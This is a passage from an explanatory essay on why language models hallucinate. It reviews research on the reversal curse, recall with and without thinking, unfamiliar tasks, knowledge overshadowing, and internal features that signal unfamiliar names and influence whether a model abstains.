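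Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a far more extreme version of this in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. Given a description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but 0% of the time if they had put the name first. In the second case, the right name was no more probable than a random one. The model could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the problem was in what it had learned.

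The team then tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Cruise when asked who her son is.

Next-token prediction is a likely explanation. Text that mentions the band Love and Money before Bobby Paterson trains a model to predict his name after the band's. To learn to predict the band's name after his, the model needs other text that mentions him first. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models answered reversed questions accurately only when training had also explicitly made them predict the first-mentioned name.

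A fact can therefore be well covered in one direction and barely covered in the other. Many texts about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but hardly any start with her. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, which they attribute to Zipf's law. For famous facts, more training text means more sentences in both orders, which may be why GPT-5 did so much better in reverse than the fine-tuned GPT-3.

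Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is purely a problem of recall. On multiple-choice questions, nine of their models did better in the reverse form than in the direct form, and the other four did about equally well in both. The researchers reason that if the models can recognize the right answer, they must have stored the link in both directions.

Choosing the right option doesn't show that a model has stored the reverse fact. The options give the model the name "Love and Money", and it can then use the forward link from the band to its bassist to check whether the option fits. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models trained to answer in both directions and found signs that they store the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found an asymmetry on recognition tasks too, where models readily identified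 facts with a common subject and a rare object but struggled with the same facts inverted. A model that fails a reverse question may therefore have stored the fact only in a form that answers the direct one.

### How thinking helps

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. This brought rare facts to about 83%, nearly the level of popular facts without thinking. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

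Thinking can help a model recall a bassist's name, even though this takes no calculation or chain of reasoning. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that the models weren't simply deriving answers from other facts, since that should also work for facts they had not encoded. The evidence isn't conclusive, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to derive it.

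The models trained to think became more consistent when they thought. If thinking only made the eight answers more varied, so that one was right by luck, these models would have become less consistent. The Gemma models, which have no such training and only followed an instruction to think step by step, did fit that explanation. They more often got at least one answer right, but less often got most of them right.

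Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated how thinking helps recall, using three models that let users switch thinking on and off. They asked each question up to 100 times and measured the share of questions that received at least one correct answer. Thinking raised this share for every model, and the gain often grew with the number of attempts. Without thinking, the models almost never produced some of the correct answers.

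Part of the benefit came from extra computation. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, so generating more tokens before the answer gives it more chances to find the fact. To test this, the team replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with the repeated sentence, and 27.9% with ordinary thinking. On a second, easier set, the corresponding scores were 45.7%, 55.4%, and 56.9%.

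A single "Let me think." helped less than longer filler, but on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit grew only up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Filler also fell short of real thinking when the team counted correct answers over many attempts.

The rest of the improvement in recall comes from the content of the thinking. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave the answer and provided the remaining facts to the model with thinking switched off. It answered correctly again, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

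Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, because recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The example of the kings slightly overstates the effect, since with the first nine listed, the model no longer has to count. But across both sets of questions, facts taken from the model's thinking helped more than filler of the same length.

Models don't necessarily make the best use of thinking by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding one open model for correct answers to trivia questions raised its exact-match score by 27.1% on that trivia set but by only 1.5% on SimpleQA, the source of SimpleQA-Verified. Exact matching also rewards the model for learning the expected format, so the 27.1% gain probably overstates how much its recall improved.

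### When thinking primes errors

A model can hallucinate the facts it brings up while thinking. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check every such fact in 100 attempts at each question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct, and in 26.4% of attempts with at least one false fact. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

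Much of this difference probably comes from the questions. A hard question about an obscure person is likely to produce both false intermediate facts and a wrong answer, without one causing the other. When the team compared attempts at the same question, those with false facts still did worse, but by much less. This comparison can't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because the team didn't insert them deliberately. Something else in an attempt might have caused both errors.

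The risk should be greatest where coverage is thin, because more of the related facts are also thinly covered. For the beekeepers' society, a model might invent a founder, then a plausible lifetime for him, and then a year to match. The answer would have a detailed but entirely made-up justification.

### How far the WikiProfile results reach

The facts in WikiProfile all come from Wikipedia pages, and Calderon and colleagues chose ones that even small models were likely to have stored. Even the "rare" facts, which come from the least-visited of these pages, are far better documented than a date that appears in one scanned newsletter. The finding that leading models encode 95–98% of facts therefore can't be extended to the long tail as a whole.

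The two definitions also bias the results in the same direction. The standard for "encoded" is generous, because passing either of two tasks is enough and the passage before the missing name averages 116 words. The team screened out answers that the passage made easy to guess, but some lucky guesses may remain. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives the model a much smaller hint, only the first token of the answer. It compares this with equally probable first tokens of wrong answers, to check that the hint alone doesn't explain the result.

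The standard for "known", on the other hand, is strict, because a model must pass all four questions about a fact. By this standard, GPT-5 could not directly recall about 35% of its encoded facts. The figure is about 17% if only the two direct questions are counted, so someone who asks about a subject in the usual direction would see roughly half as many failures as the 35% figure implies.

A failure in WikiProfile also isn't always a hallucination. The grade leaves out responses such as "I don't know", so a model that abstained seven times and gave one wrong answer would get a grade of zero. A wrong answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" also counts as incorrect, even though the model expressed doubt. Abstentions can't explain most of the failures, because the team excluded few facts for lack of gradable responses. But the team told models to respond only with the answer, which discourages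 them from expressing doubt, so in ordinary conversation some of these failures might be hedged guesses or abstentions instead.

### Facts that appear only once

The minimum error rate in the singleton bound comes only from facts absent from the training data. Failures to recall stored facts add further errors, so a real model can do much worse than a learner that remembers everything it has read.

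*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, on facts about names that appear exactly once in that data, so each fact can appear at most once as well. Classifiers that read the models' internal activity scored about 84% on these facts. The models themselves answered about 54% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. The two scores come from different tests, so the 30-point gap does not measure the share of facts that the models stored but could not recall. The gap was smaller in larger models. The results do suggest that a single appearance can leave usable information in a model.

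Accuracy was much lower for facts that the models could not have seen. The OLMo 2 models scored 33–44% on multiple-choice questions about events after the training data ended, compared with 70–83% on material from the training data. Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any of the models could answer without seeing the answer options, which lowers the 33–44% range somewhat. Showing the models a few sample questions with answers hardly helped.

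Thinking can help a model recall a founding date that it has stored but can't recall immediately. If the date was never in the training data, thinking can at most narrow the guess.

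## Tasks unlike those in the training data

A model can have every fact it needs and still go wrong because the task is unusual. Thousands of training documents describe how to split a restaurant bill, but a request to split one can still be unfamiliar in its content, procedure, length or format. The prices may be in a currency the model has rarely seen, or everyone may have to pay in proportion to how long they stayed. The bill may have 400 items, or it may be typed as one long line with the prices spelled out in words.

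Researchers say that such a request lies outside the training distribution, the mix of texts a model learned from, with each kind weighted by how often it occurs. The total variation distance is one measure of how far users' requests are from this mix. It is the largest difference between any group's share of users' requests and its share of the training data. If expense claims make up 30% of a company's requests but 1% of the training data, the distance is at least 0.29. If the two mixes have nothing in common, it is 1.

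### Teaching small models a cipher

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell exactly which tasks are new to a commercial model. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters. The puzzles use two operations. A cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. In the main tests, each puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before its final answer.

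The models solved every puzzle that used a pair of operations from their training. In one test, the training data included three of the four possible pairs, leaving out the double shift. The models had practised shifting, but they solved just 0.01% of the double-shift puzzles, even though they always got the intermediate string right. Zhao and colleagues think that the models copied the most similar pair they had practised. For APPLE, that would mean correctly writing PPLEA and then applying the cipher instead of a second shift.

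A model could also give a correct answer without following the requested steps. Some models learned only to apply the cipher and then the shift. When tested on the reverse order, they got every final answer right but every intermediate string wrong. The two orders give the same result, so the models could still apply the cipher first.

Models scored zero on new arrangements of familiar letters. After training on four-letter strings, they also scored zero on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to reach the usual length. To test the effect of format, the team randomly inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the puzzles. Accuracy fell steadily, mainly when the changes affected the string or the names of the operations. Such changes arguably alter a puzzle's content as well as its format.

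The models closed this gap quickly with further training, even though only about 0.015% of the examples in the new training mix showed the new operations. A few examples of a procedure can therefore help a model with every puzzle that uses it, whereas learning a few people's birthdays doesn't help it with anyone else's.

### From small models to large ones

The models trained from scratch had at most 3 billion parameters and no ordinary language in their training data. To test whether the results apply more widely, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models on the same puzzles. The table shows the share of puzzles that each model solved exactly.

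| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of puzzle as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of practised operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Pair with one new operation | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the puzzle | 32.3% | 9.96% |

The pattern is the same, but the row for one operation suggests caution. Both models failed the one-operation puzzles every time, even though these are easier than puzzles with two operations. Fine-tuning only on two-step puzzles probably taught the models to always write two steps. This habit comes from narrow training, so it is weak evidence about models trained on problems of many lengths and kinds. Because the experiments trained each model on only one kind of task, they can't show how much variety a model needs before it starts to handle new combinations.

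Zhao and colleagues also prove a theorem that is easy to misread. With high probability,

error on new requests ≤ error in training + 2*B*Δ + a sampling term,

where *B* is the largest possible loss on one request and Δ is the total variation distance. This is an upper limit. If each answer counts as simply right or wrong, *B* is 1, and the limit passes 100% as soon as Δ exceeds 0.5. For a completely new kind of task, the theorem therefore allows total failure and perfect success alike, and only experiments can tell which will happen.

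Experiments on length can also be misleading. A widely discussed study tested models on river-crossing puzzles with more and more passengers, and reported that the models failed whenever there were more than five pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that those larger puzzles had no solution, because the boat always held just three people.

### How a common pattern displaces the right one

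The cipher models seem to have fallen back on the most similar procedure they had learned. Something similar happens when models recall facts. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. "North Korea" is so strongly associated with him that the word "singer" had too little effect. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this "knowledge overshadowing", in which a common condition in a request can suppress a rarer one.

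The team measured the effect in a follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025). It considers pairs of statements that share most of their words but have different endings, as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" do. Overshadowing occurs when a model gives the rare beginning the common ending, "Happy Groundhog Year". The researchers trained models on artificial statements of this kind, in which the common version appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the rare one. They divided the rate of such errors by the rate at which the model completed the common version correctly. The result, *R*, followed

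*R* = α × log(*P*/*P*c),

where *P* is the ratio of common to rare statements, and α and *P*c are constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much overshadowing as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since an error rate can't grow forever.

Overshadowing also increased when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the statement. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer", one of seven words, distinguishes the singer from the politician. All the training statements were true, so the models hadn't learned the errors from their data.

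More surprisingly, overshadowing was more common in larger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and so merge rare patterns into common ones. But the models tested had at most 13 billion parameters and completed statements without thinking first, so the finding doesn't show that today's largest models, which can think before answering, are the most prone to such errors.

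Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the competition between patterns in terms of probability. In their model, a request contains cues, and each cue suggests a task. In the question "The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?", the distance suggests choosing the easier way to travel, which favours walking. The car wash suggests bringing the car, which requires driving. A simplified version of their formula is

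odds of the shortcut = (how common the shortcut pattern is ÷ how common the right pattern is) × (how well the request fits the shortcut ÷ how well it fits the right pattern).

Suppose training texts about walking short distances are 500 times as common as texts about taking a car to be serviced. Even if a request fits the car-servicing texts 50 times as well, the model will still be 10 times as likely to recommend walking as driving.

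The main theorem assumes that how well a pattern fits the request has no effect, so the model follows the more common pattern. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. A more general version in the appendix gives the request a limited effect and shows that the model still follows a shortcut if it is common enough.

### Measuring the pull of a short distance

The car wash question spread on social media in February 2026, after four chat assistants recommended walking. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how models weigh the two cues. They recorded the exact probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the distance to the car wash rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same question about going to a coffee shop.

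None of the seven models preferred driving at every distance, as a model would if it accounted for the need to have the car at the car wash. Their preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for coffee, except that the car wash shifted the odds toward driving by a roughly constant factor, which ranged from about 7 to about 24,000 across the models. At 100 metres, six of the seven still preferred walking, and they switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

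The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive", but only because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. These results fit well with Hu and colleagues' general version, in which the unstated condition counts as evidence but enough evidence on the other side can outweigh it. They don't fit the strict assumption that the request makes no difference.

GPT-OSS-120B's results also show why counting correct answers can mislead. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which changing a few words removes the hidden condition. In one pair, the user has to move a couch in one version and a lamp in the other. GPT-5.4 chose the more demanding option 92% of the time when it was necessary, but also 31% of the time when it wasn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rates were 99% and 12%, close to the human raters' 96% and 10%. The comparison slightly favors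 the humans because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

### Knowing the facts and choosing the wrong answer

The model in the car wash example has surely learned that a car wash needs a car. Hu and colleagues tested whether models make the same kind of error with facts about people. They wrote 2,925 questions, each about two scientists with similar careers. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Both fit the rest of the description, but Einstein received the Nobel Prize, so the answer is Witten.

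Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose wrongly in 2.5% of cases on a low thinking setting, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 37.2% without thinking. Gemini helped to write the questions, so its score may not be comparable. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%, and six of the eight combinations of model and thinking setting produced no errors. The models can evidently compare two people when given the facts.

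The team also asked about each deciding fact separately, with questions such as "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. These cases made up 61% of its wrong choices. When it missed at least one of the two facts, it chose wrongly 40% of the time.

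Hu and colleagues conclude that ignorance of both facts explains few of the errors, at most 5.5% for any model. This figure understates ignorance because, in each pair, the correct answer is yes to one of the separate questions and no to the other, so a model that knows nothing and always answers yes gets exactly one right. Lucky guesses can also make a model appear to know both facts. Still, the 19% error rate among pairs where the model got both facts right is probably too high to be explained by luck alone.

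Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for familiar names would produce. GPT-5.2 with more thinking chose wrongly in 8.2% of these cases and in 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues infer that the shortcut is a specific association, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, and has little to do with fame. They didn't measure how common these associations are in the training data, which is secret.

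A simpler explanation is that a famous person's life is well covered in the training data, so a model can more easily recall the fact that rules them out. Another of the team's results supports this. In all eight combinations, a model made more errors when it was missing the fact that rules out the wrong scientist than when it was missing the fact about the right one.

### A familiar puzzle with a different prize

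In the classic Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door, reveals a goat, and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three, because the first choice is right only a third of the time and the host never reveals the car. The puzzle appears in many books and web pages, nearly always with the answer "switch".

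Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, changed what the contestant wants. Two doors now hide sheep and one hides a car. One of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a fortune to get it back, so the contestant wants that sheep. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens, at random, one of the other doors that hides a sheep. It turns out to be the ordinary one. Imagine 900 such games, with each first choice equally common:

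| First choice | Games | Host reveals the ordinary sheep | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaire's sheep | 300 | 300 | Stay |
| Ordinary sheep | 300 | 0 | (does not arise) |
| Car | 300 | 150 | Switch |

The contestant sees the ordinary sheep in 450 games, and staying wins 300 of them, so the chance of winning by staying is 2/3. The team's collection *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026) derives the same result from Bayes' theorem. Several models answered "switch", which is the right answer to the classic puzzle.

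Avena and colleagues tested 16 configurations of recent models, with and without thinking. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises but only 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones, most of which need no advanced mathematics. On well-known paradoxes, accuracy fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised the problem with a new story. Some of this drop may come from the new stories being longer and stranger. But a few of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle anyway, which would make the measured drop too small.

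Older models did worse on such changes. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, with changed answers. Models that were nearly perfect on the originals often gave the memorised solution to an altered puzzle. OpenAI's o3, which generates reasoning before answering, solved 60% of the altered puzzles, and GPT-4o, which doesn't, solved 30%.

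Newer models still have the weakness. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with irrelevant numbers that invite a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. The team rewrote the requests until a strong model failed on them and kept the ones it failed on, so this score doesn't show how often Claude fails on ordinary requests. On Hu and colleagues' 500 questions about everyday choices, which weren't selected this way, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

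Whether all these errors count as hallucinations depends partly on the definition. "Walk to the car wash" is bad advice more than a false statement, while "switching gives you a better chance" is plainly false. The same mechanism appears to produce both errors.

### Rarely used programming interfaces

A model can work out the logic of a program, but to use someone else's software it must also know the exact names of that software's functions, which are mostly arbitrary. The function that copies a folder might be called copy_folder, clone_folder or duplicate_dir, and the only way to find out is to check the documentation. A name that follows the usual conventions looks right but may not exist.

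*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain et al., 2024) tested how often models write valid calls to cloud services, grouping the functions by how often they appear in public code. GPT-4o wrote valid calls only about 39% of the time for rarely used functions, and did far better on common ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones have probably learned more of these names. But however good a model is at programming, its training data won't include the current name of a function released or renamed after that data ended.

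A program that calls a nonexistent function usually stops with an error message, and the programmer or the model can then look up the right name, whereas a wrong founding date produces no error message. Running a program is a weaker test of its logic, since a program that calls only real functions can still calculate the wrong thing.

### Languages with little text

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested six families of open models in 30 languages and found no correlation between the hallucination rate in a language and how much text that language has online. They trained a detector on data machine-translated from English to mark the hallucinated parts of long answers, then divided the number of hallucinated tokens by answer length to get the rate. The models produced more hallucinated tokens in languages with more online text, but their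 answers in those languages were also longer.

Dividing hallucinated tokens by total tokens hides how much false text an answer contains. An answer of 400 tokens with 40 hallucinated ones has the same rate as an answer of 100 tokens with 10, but it contains four times as much false text and probably more true text too. A low rate could also come from short, vague answers.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the detector may work less well in languages with little text. The researchers checked it against human annotations in five languages, all with plenty of text. If it misses more hallucinations in languages with less text, it could hide a real difference between languages.

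The correlation might also be weak because coverage of a language is different from coverage of a fact. A model trained on English and German texts about Einstein may be able to use that information to answer a question in Icelandic, if it has learned enough Icelandic to process the question. The risk of hallucination is higher for local facts, since texts that mention an Icelandic village society are likely to be few and written in Icelandic.

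### New mathematics and the role of a checker

Unfamiliar tasks do not always lead to fabrication, and models can make discoveries when working on them. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis said that any method must take time that grows exponentially with *n*, but the refutation gives a method whose time grows more slowly.

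The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis came with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm without human input.

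The model avoided error even though nobody had found this result before and no training document could have contained it. The most common pattern in the training data was probably misleading too, because many published proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it.

One explanation is that a proof can be derived and checked by computer, while an arbitrary fact can't be. The checker lets a system keep trying until a proof passes. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct, 5,000 independent attempts have about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one correct proof, which the checker can pick out. A system can therefore produce a flawless proof even if its model makes things up most of the time. Published successes don't show how many attempts failed first.

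The same method can't produce a stranger's birthday. A model could list all 365 dates, but to pick the right one, a checker would need a record of the birthday, and a model with access to that record could read the date directly. Lean can check a proof using only the rules of logic and the definitions in the problem, without being given the answer. Arbitrary facts also take a lot of training data to learn. Mohsin and colleagues give a theorem that the number of training examples needed to learn independent yes-or-no facts grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. A rule takes much less. A person can learn the 13-letter cipher from one sentence and apply it to any of the 308,915,776 strings of six letters.

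It is not enough that an answer can be derived, because a check helps only if someone, or the model itself, carries it out. The correct answer to the sheep puzzle takes three lines of arithmetic, and a short program could simulate the game 10,000 times and show that staying wins about two thirds of the time. Several models still gave the familiar answer.

Thinking can help with this by letting a model reject a familiar answer that doesn't fit. On the questions about scientists, more thinking cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%. But it cut GPT-5.2's only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini did slightly worse with more thinking. Unlike Lean, a model can repeat its original mistake when it reviews its own reasoning.

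Many everyday tasks also have no equivalent of Lean. A program could easily check a travel plan against a list of conditions, but it would approve walking to the car wash unless someone had listed the condition that the models overlooked, which is that the car has to be there.

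## Why a model answers instead of saying it does not know

A model that can't recall or work out an answer can still say it doesn't know, but often it doesn't do so. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

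Thin coverage left the assistants without a good answer, but it doesn't explain why they answered anyway. A failure to detect that the term was unfamiliar may not be the reason, because researchers who looked inside several models found internal signals that distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones. Whether a model then abstains seems to depend largely on how developers train and test it.

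### How models register unfamiliar names

A model represents each token in a text as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A sparse autoencoder breaks this list down into features, recurring patterns that often match a recognizable concept. Only a few features are active at a time.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool to look for features that indicate whether a model recognizes a name. They tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names.

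In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The feature that best identified known names responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the one that best identified unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

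To find out whether these features affect what a model does, the team strengthened them while the model was reading a question:

new state = old state + α × the feature's pattern

They chose α so that the addition was about twice as large as the state. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect in the other direction, but it could still cause a hallucination. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the known-name feature was strengthened.

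The team had found these features in the base model. The features' effect on the assistant suggests that post-training taught the model to use a signal it already had. But the model was bad at putting this signal into words. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown film or player, it tended towards "yes".

### Familiar names with unfamiliar facts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features interact when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, answers or declines a question. In this model, any question from a user activates features for declining to answer. A familiar name activates known-entity features, which suppress the declining features, and the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, the declining features stay active and the model abstains.

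When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. When asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it said it couldn't tell. The researchers then artificially activated the known-entity features, and the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without intervention if a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the declining features, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

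If other models work this way, the most dangerous questions ask about a very familiar subject but need a fact that the training data barely covers, such as who ran Harvard's dining hall in 1911. The familiar name can keep a model from saying it does not know. A question about a completely unknown subject, such as the Marlowe Guild of Tidal Clockmakers, contains nothing familiar to have that effect.

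Other features might help with such cases. Ferrando and colleagues found one in an earlier Gemma assistant that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. Given one wrong answer and one correct answer, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, which is better than chance (50%) but too low for a model to rely on. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

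### Whether models use the signal

Several studies in 2026 repeated these experiments and generally confirmed that strengthening such features changes how often models abstain. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) moved a model's state along a pattern that separates familiar from unfamiliar names. A large push in one direction made the model decline about 98% of questions about entities it knew, and a push in the other direction reduced abstention on unfamiliar entities to about 2%.

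Such large pushes can have effects that never occur in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, strengthened Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature in the same way and raised abstention on unknown entities from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature to a value near the top of its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance.

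Che and Li also matched questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from the unknown-entity questions into the known-entity ones reproduced only about 12% of this difference, so although this single feature tracks familiarity, it isn't the main reason the model abstains.

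In another model, Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li got better results with a broader pattern, the average difference between the model's states for known and unknown names. Copying each question's value along this pattern reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. But removing the pattern from questions about unknown entities hardly reduced abstention, probably because the model carries the same information in several places.

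One of their experiments tested the effect of coverage by comparing common and rare names for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its rare abbreviation, BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the model's whole state from the common name into the question with the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain. Copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it, so strengthening the signal that a name is familiar did not supply the missing fact.

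A model can make up an answer even when its internal state clearly signals that the subject is unfamiliar. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real entities and invented ones, such as a country called Norlandia, whose capital the model was asked to name. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state perfectly separated the two groups from the fifth of its 26 layers onward. The model still made up answers about roughly 70% of the invented entities.

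Names like Norlandia sound invented, so the classifier may have relied on the sound. However, one component of the model also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, which the sound of a name would not explain. When the team strengthened one of the patterns that distinguished real entities from invented ones, fabrication fell to about 40%. Strengthening another pattern, which separated them just as well, increased fabrication. The pattern that made the model abstain was nearly unrelated to either, and the team found the same weak relationship in the base model.

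Abstaining isn't the default in every model, either. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, 784 questions. It answered 30% correctly and 51% wrongly, and abstained on 19%. All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after the training data ended, nearly all of which mention a year. The model never abstained on the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got two thirds of them wrong. It had apparently learned to abstain on questions about recent years, but not on other questions it couldn't answer.

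Kazei changed Qwen's internal state so that nearly all the responses that had been wrong answers began like abstentions. Only about a third went on to abstain, and the rest still gave an answer. The opposite change turned most abstentions into wrong answers but left correct answers alone. The pattern Kazei changed in the internal state seems to control whether the model starts by declining, and to have little to do with what the model has stored.

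*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found larger differences between models when it measured how well a panel of them recognized various names. Some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always produced a confident biography. The same shortage of text about these people affects both groups, so coverage alone can't explain the difference.

### What post-training teaches a model to do when unsure

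Post-training can unintentionally teach a model to answer questions when it doesn't know the answer. The people who write example answers often know things the model doesn't. If a model has never seen the founding date of a beekeepers' society, an example that gives the date trains it to state a date it has no basis for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model on sets of questions and answers, and varied the share of facts that the model hadn't known beforehand. The model learned the new facts more slowly than examples that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned the new facts, it became more likely to give wrong answers about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided much of this increase in errors, because by then the model had learned most of the familiar examples and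 few of the new ones.

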